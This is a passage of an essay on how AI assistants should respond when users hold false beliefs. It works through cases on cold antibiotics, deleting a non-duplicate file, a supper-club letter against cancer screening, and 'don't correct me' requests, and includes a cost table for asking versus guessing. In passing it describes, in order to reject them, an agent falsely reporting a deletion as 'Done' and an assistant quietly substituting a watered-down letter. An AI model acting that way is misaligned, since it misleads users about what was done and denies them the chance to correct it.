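The case for *following the request* is stronger than it appears in the table. If only 13 questions in 100 contain a false assumption, an assistant that takes people at their word will usually be right to do so. Users also know things about their aims that they never mention. The man who requested the slow train for its sea view got what he wanted only if the assistant did as he asked.

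But in the antibiotic case the assistant can't follow the request honestly, because naming the best antibiotic for a cold implies that there is one. In the file case the assistant can do exactly what the user said, but the user may then lose a week's work that a one-sentence warning would have saved. The policy is sensible when correcting the mistake wouldn't change what the person does. If someone asks for a birthday poem about Edison inventing the first light bulb, the assistant can write the poem and mention in passing that other people had made light bulbs earlier.

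*Serving the aim* is appealing because people often want a result and don't care how they get it. A driver who asks for the coast road to save time will be glad if the navigation system takes her around a landslide and tells her so, but she may be less glad if she also wanted to see her mother on the coast.

Whether to act on a guess about someone's aim or to ask depends on how good the guess is, what a wrong guess would cost, and how much trouble it is to ask. Suppose that serving the right aim is worth 10, that serving the wrong one costs $L$, and that asking always gets the right answer but costs $c$. If $q$ is the probability that the assistant has guessed the aim correctly, acting without asking is better only if

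$$10q - L(1-q) > 10 - c$$

which means that $q$ must be greater than $1 - c/(10+L)$. The table shows how sure the assistant must be.

| | A wrong guess costs 10 | A wrong guess costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The user is there to answer (asking costs 1) | 95% | 99% |
| The user is hard to reach (asking costs 8) | 60% | 93% |

An assistant in a conversation is nearly always in the top row, because the user can answer in seconds. The tests described earlier show that language models are not that good at guessing the aim behind a request, even after ten turns of conversation. So when an assistant can ask about the user's aim, it should seldom act on a guess. When it can't ask, guessing is more reasonable, but only if the user could easily correct a wrong guess.

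*Informing the person and then following their decision* avoids most of these problems. It corrects the mistake, doesn't require the assistant to guess the person's aims perfectly, and lets the assistant learn what the person wants once they know the facts. Both developers also mostly ask for this approach. Four objections to it seem serious.

One objection to correcting the user is that the assistant may be wrong. This is a good reason to give evidence with the correction and to present doubts as doubts. It is a much stronger objection to serving the user's underlying aim without mentioning the correction, since the user then can't dispute it.

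Informing people can also turn into wearing them down. Conversations with AI models can weaken even conspiracy beliefs, so an assistant that keeps raising a correction might get its way without overriding the user's decision. It should therefore state the correction once, with its reasons, and return to it only if the user does or something new comes up.

A third objection is that people may not believe the correction. Suppose a man with diabetes wants a plan for replacing his insulin with cinnamon. The assistant tells him that this could kill him, and he replies that doctors are hiding the truth. Writing the plan because he has now "decided" would be deeply wrong. The assistant can respect his decision without helping him carry it out. It can refuse to write the plan, say why, and leave him as free as he was before. Askell and Carlsmith call this being a "transparent conscientious objector".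 Refusing to help him needs less justification than forcing him to act differently, as in the case of the doctor and the useless antibiotic.

The last objection is that some decisions aren't the user's to make, which is the difficulty with Ruth's letter.

### Which antibiotic is best for a cold?

A question with a false premise is the easiest of the four cases because the user is present, nothing has happened yet, and a correction takes one sentence. The assistant should begin by saying that antibiotics don't work on colds, so that a user who reads only the first line still gets the important part. It should then cover what the user presumably wants to know, such as how to feel better and which symptoms are a reason to see a doctor.

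Recommending rest and a painkiller without mentioning antibiotics would be worse, even though the advice is good. The user would still believe antibiotics cure colds, and might take some left over from last year. He might also think the assistant had misread his question.

Once the user knows that antibiotics don't treat colds, he may still want an answer. Perhaps he has had a fever for ten days and suspects a bacterial infection, in which case the assistant was wrong to assume he had an ordinary cold. Or he may be writing a scene in which a doctor in 1955 prescribes penicillin for a cold. The assistant can then help, because the request no longer rests on the mistake, if it ever did.

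The assistant should be more careful when the user asks on someone else's behalf, because that person bears the risk if the user acts on a false belief. If a mother asks which of her leftover antibiotics to give her three-year-old, the assistant should tell her clearly not to give the child any of them, and should not supply a dose even if she insists.

### The file that is not a duplicate

Suppose Tom tells an AI agent that can act on his computer to delete "budget copy" because it duplicates "budget". The agent compares the two files and finds that the copy contains a page of corrections that the original lacks. Tom's belief is easy to check, so the agent can be practically certain that he is wrong. It is much less certain what he would want if he knew, since the corrections might be a week's work or a draft that he abandoned.

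If Tom is at his desk, the agent should tell him what is on the extra page and wait for his reply. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models that when a user may have made a mistake, they should lean towards asking for confirmation before doing anything potentially costly. If Tom replies that he knows about the corrections and doesn't need them, the agent should delete the file, because his request is now informed.

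If Tom is on a plane and the agent needs the disk space tonight, the agent should look for a step he can undo. In one of OpenAI's examples from the same document, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the assistant offers to archive them instead. The agent could similarly move Tom's file to a backup drive and leave him a note. This serves his probable aim and leaves the decision to him, because he can still delete the file when he lands.

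A step that the user can undo can still do harm, however. If Tom wants the file gone because it lists everybody's salary and he is selling the laptop in the morning, a copy on another drive could be exactly what he wanted to avoid. The agent must at least not report that it has deleted the file. If it says "I moved it because it wasn't a duplicate" instead of "Done", Tom can correct a bad guess.

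Asking can also become a nuisance. If Tom wants to remove 2,000 duplicates and the agent asks about each one, he will learn to click "yes" without reading, a danger OpenAI also mentions. The agent would do better to compare all the files, delete those that match exactly, and show him one list of the 14 that don't.

Tom could try to avoid the questions by telling the agent to delete everything without asking. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 revision changed the control of side effects from a fixed rule to a default that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an AI model, that it made no practical difference given what users could already do. Either way, Tom's permission may rest on the same mistake as his request. If he said "don't ask" because he was sure that all 2,000 files were duplicates, he wasn't thinking about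 the 14 that aren't. The agent should delete the rest without asking and keep those 14 until he has seen the list.

Tom's answer carries less weight if the file belongs to somebody else. Suppose the folder is shared and the corrections are a colleague's only record of her work. Tom can say he doesn't need them, but that isn't enough reason for the agent to destroy them. It should suggest asking her.

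### A letter to the supper club

Ruth asks an assistant to write to the other members of her supper club and tell them that the diet keeps their blood from becoming acidic and that they no longer need cancer screening. She believes both claims and wants to spare her friends an unpleasant procedure.

This is also the kind of request that models have handled worst. The user asks for persuasive writing, states the false claim confidently, and is a kind person whom the assistant may try to please.

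As before, the assistant should start by telling Ruth that food doesn't change the acidity of her blood and that people on the diet still need screening. This may be enough, because she wants to protect her friends, and her letter could lead some of them to die of cancers that screening would have caught.

But suppose Ruth doesn't believe the assistant and tells it to write the letter anyway. If the letter were to her own doctor, explaining why *she* is declining a screening appointment, the assistant could reasonably help. The decision is hers, the doctor won't believe the theory, and the letter might start a useful conversation. The members of the supper club, however, trust Ruth, haven't heard the correction, and have made no decision for the assistant to respect. A user's right to make decisions about her own life doesn't extend to whether other people's cancers are found.

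So the assistant should refuse to write that screening is unnecessary. The main reason is that people could get hurt, not that the assistant would be lying, since the letter would go out in Ruth's name. The refusal limits Ruth only a little, because she can write the letter herself. The assistant shouldn't warn the members behind her back. OpenAI says that even when a user is having difficulty with a colleague, a model may offer advice but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

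The assistant also shouldn't quietly write a different letter, with two warm paragraphs about the supper club and no claim about screening, and hope that Ruth doesn't notice. That would serve her aim of protecting her friends, but Askell and Carlsmith list unannounced watered-down help among the things they don't want from Claude. It would probably also fail, because Ruth would notice that the main point was missing and add it. If the assistant says openly that it will write about the recipes, the company and the benefits of eating vegetables, but not about skipping screening, she knows what she is getting.

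An assistant has less reason to refuse when the claim is less dangerous to readers or harder to settle. If Ruth wants to tell the club that the diet gave her more energy, the assistant can write that, because it reports her own experience. If a patient with chronic fatigue syndrome wants to write to a newspaper about graded exercise, on which experts disagree, the assistant should help her make her case and tell her what the other side would say. An assistant that refused to write anything an authority disputed would have refused to help patients like her before the official guidance changed.

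### "Please don't correct me"

Suppose Leo asks an assistant to help him plan a week at home with a bad cold and adds, "No lectures, and don't correct me." What he wants depends on why he said it.

The user may have heard the correction already. If he writes, "I know antibiotics don't work on colds, but help me ask my doctor for some," he has the relevant belief right, and repeating it would be nagging. The doctor can still refuse. Or the user may only want help with the wording. An assistant can leave a factual error alone if the user asks it to, just as an editor polishing a memoir can leave a wrong date alone at the author's request.

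The hard case is a mistake that Leo doesn't know about and that could seriously harm him. He plans to take two cold remedies every four hours, thinking they are different drugs. Both contain paracetamol, and together they exceed the safe daily dose. When he asked for no corrections, he was probably thinking of remarks about antibiotics or getting more sleep, not of liver damage.

The assistant should tell Leo, in one sentence, that the two remedies contain the same drug and that the combined dose is dangerous. This goes against what he said, but Nadia had much better grounds for asking to hear nothing about her Huntington's test. She knew what kind of news she was declining, it would have hurt her, and there was little she could do about it. Leo hasn't considered this danger. The news would irritate him only for a moment, and he can act on it by putting one of the boxes back in the cupboard.

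For smaller risks, the assistant can let the user choose whether to hear the details. With a memoir, it could say, "I noticed a couple of factual slips, if you'd like a list." As with a medical finding, the offer itself reveals that there is something to know, but this is acceptable for the author of a memoir. It would be strange to warn someone about an overdose by saying, "There's a problem with one of the doses. Do you want to know what it is?"

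A request not to be corrected also doesn't entitle Leo to agreement. Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to keep its opinions to itself but want it to basically never lie or actively deceive. If Leo asks, "So this will clear up my cold faster, right?", the assistant should answer truthfully, even though he asked not to be corrected.

It is unclear how far models would obey a user who told them not to correct him. Sturgeon and colleagues gave nine models from 2026 two contrasting instructions. One told them to support the user's autonomy and help with informed choices, and the other told them to be direct and avoid unnecessary caveats. The choice of instruction changed the models' scores for leaving important decisions to the user by an average of 30 percentage points, but their scores for correcting misinformation by only about 3. Four of the nine corrected misinformation slightly better when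 told to avoid caveats. Perhaps the models didn't treat a factual correction as an unnecessary caveat. "Don't correct me" is a much plainer instruction, and they might well follow it even when they shouldn't.

Assistants that remember earlier conversations can also apply a user's request not to be corrected more widely than intended. If Leo said "don't correct my facts" in March, while he was writing a comic novel about a quack doctor, he didn't mean it to cover his medicine in December. According to Mowshowitz, under the revised Model Spec models should use what they know about a user's history without overgeneralising from it. The assistant should therefore leave the quack's remedies in the novel uncorrected, but still check what Leo says about his own medicine against the label.
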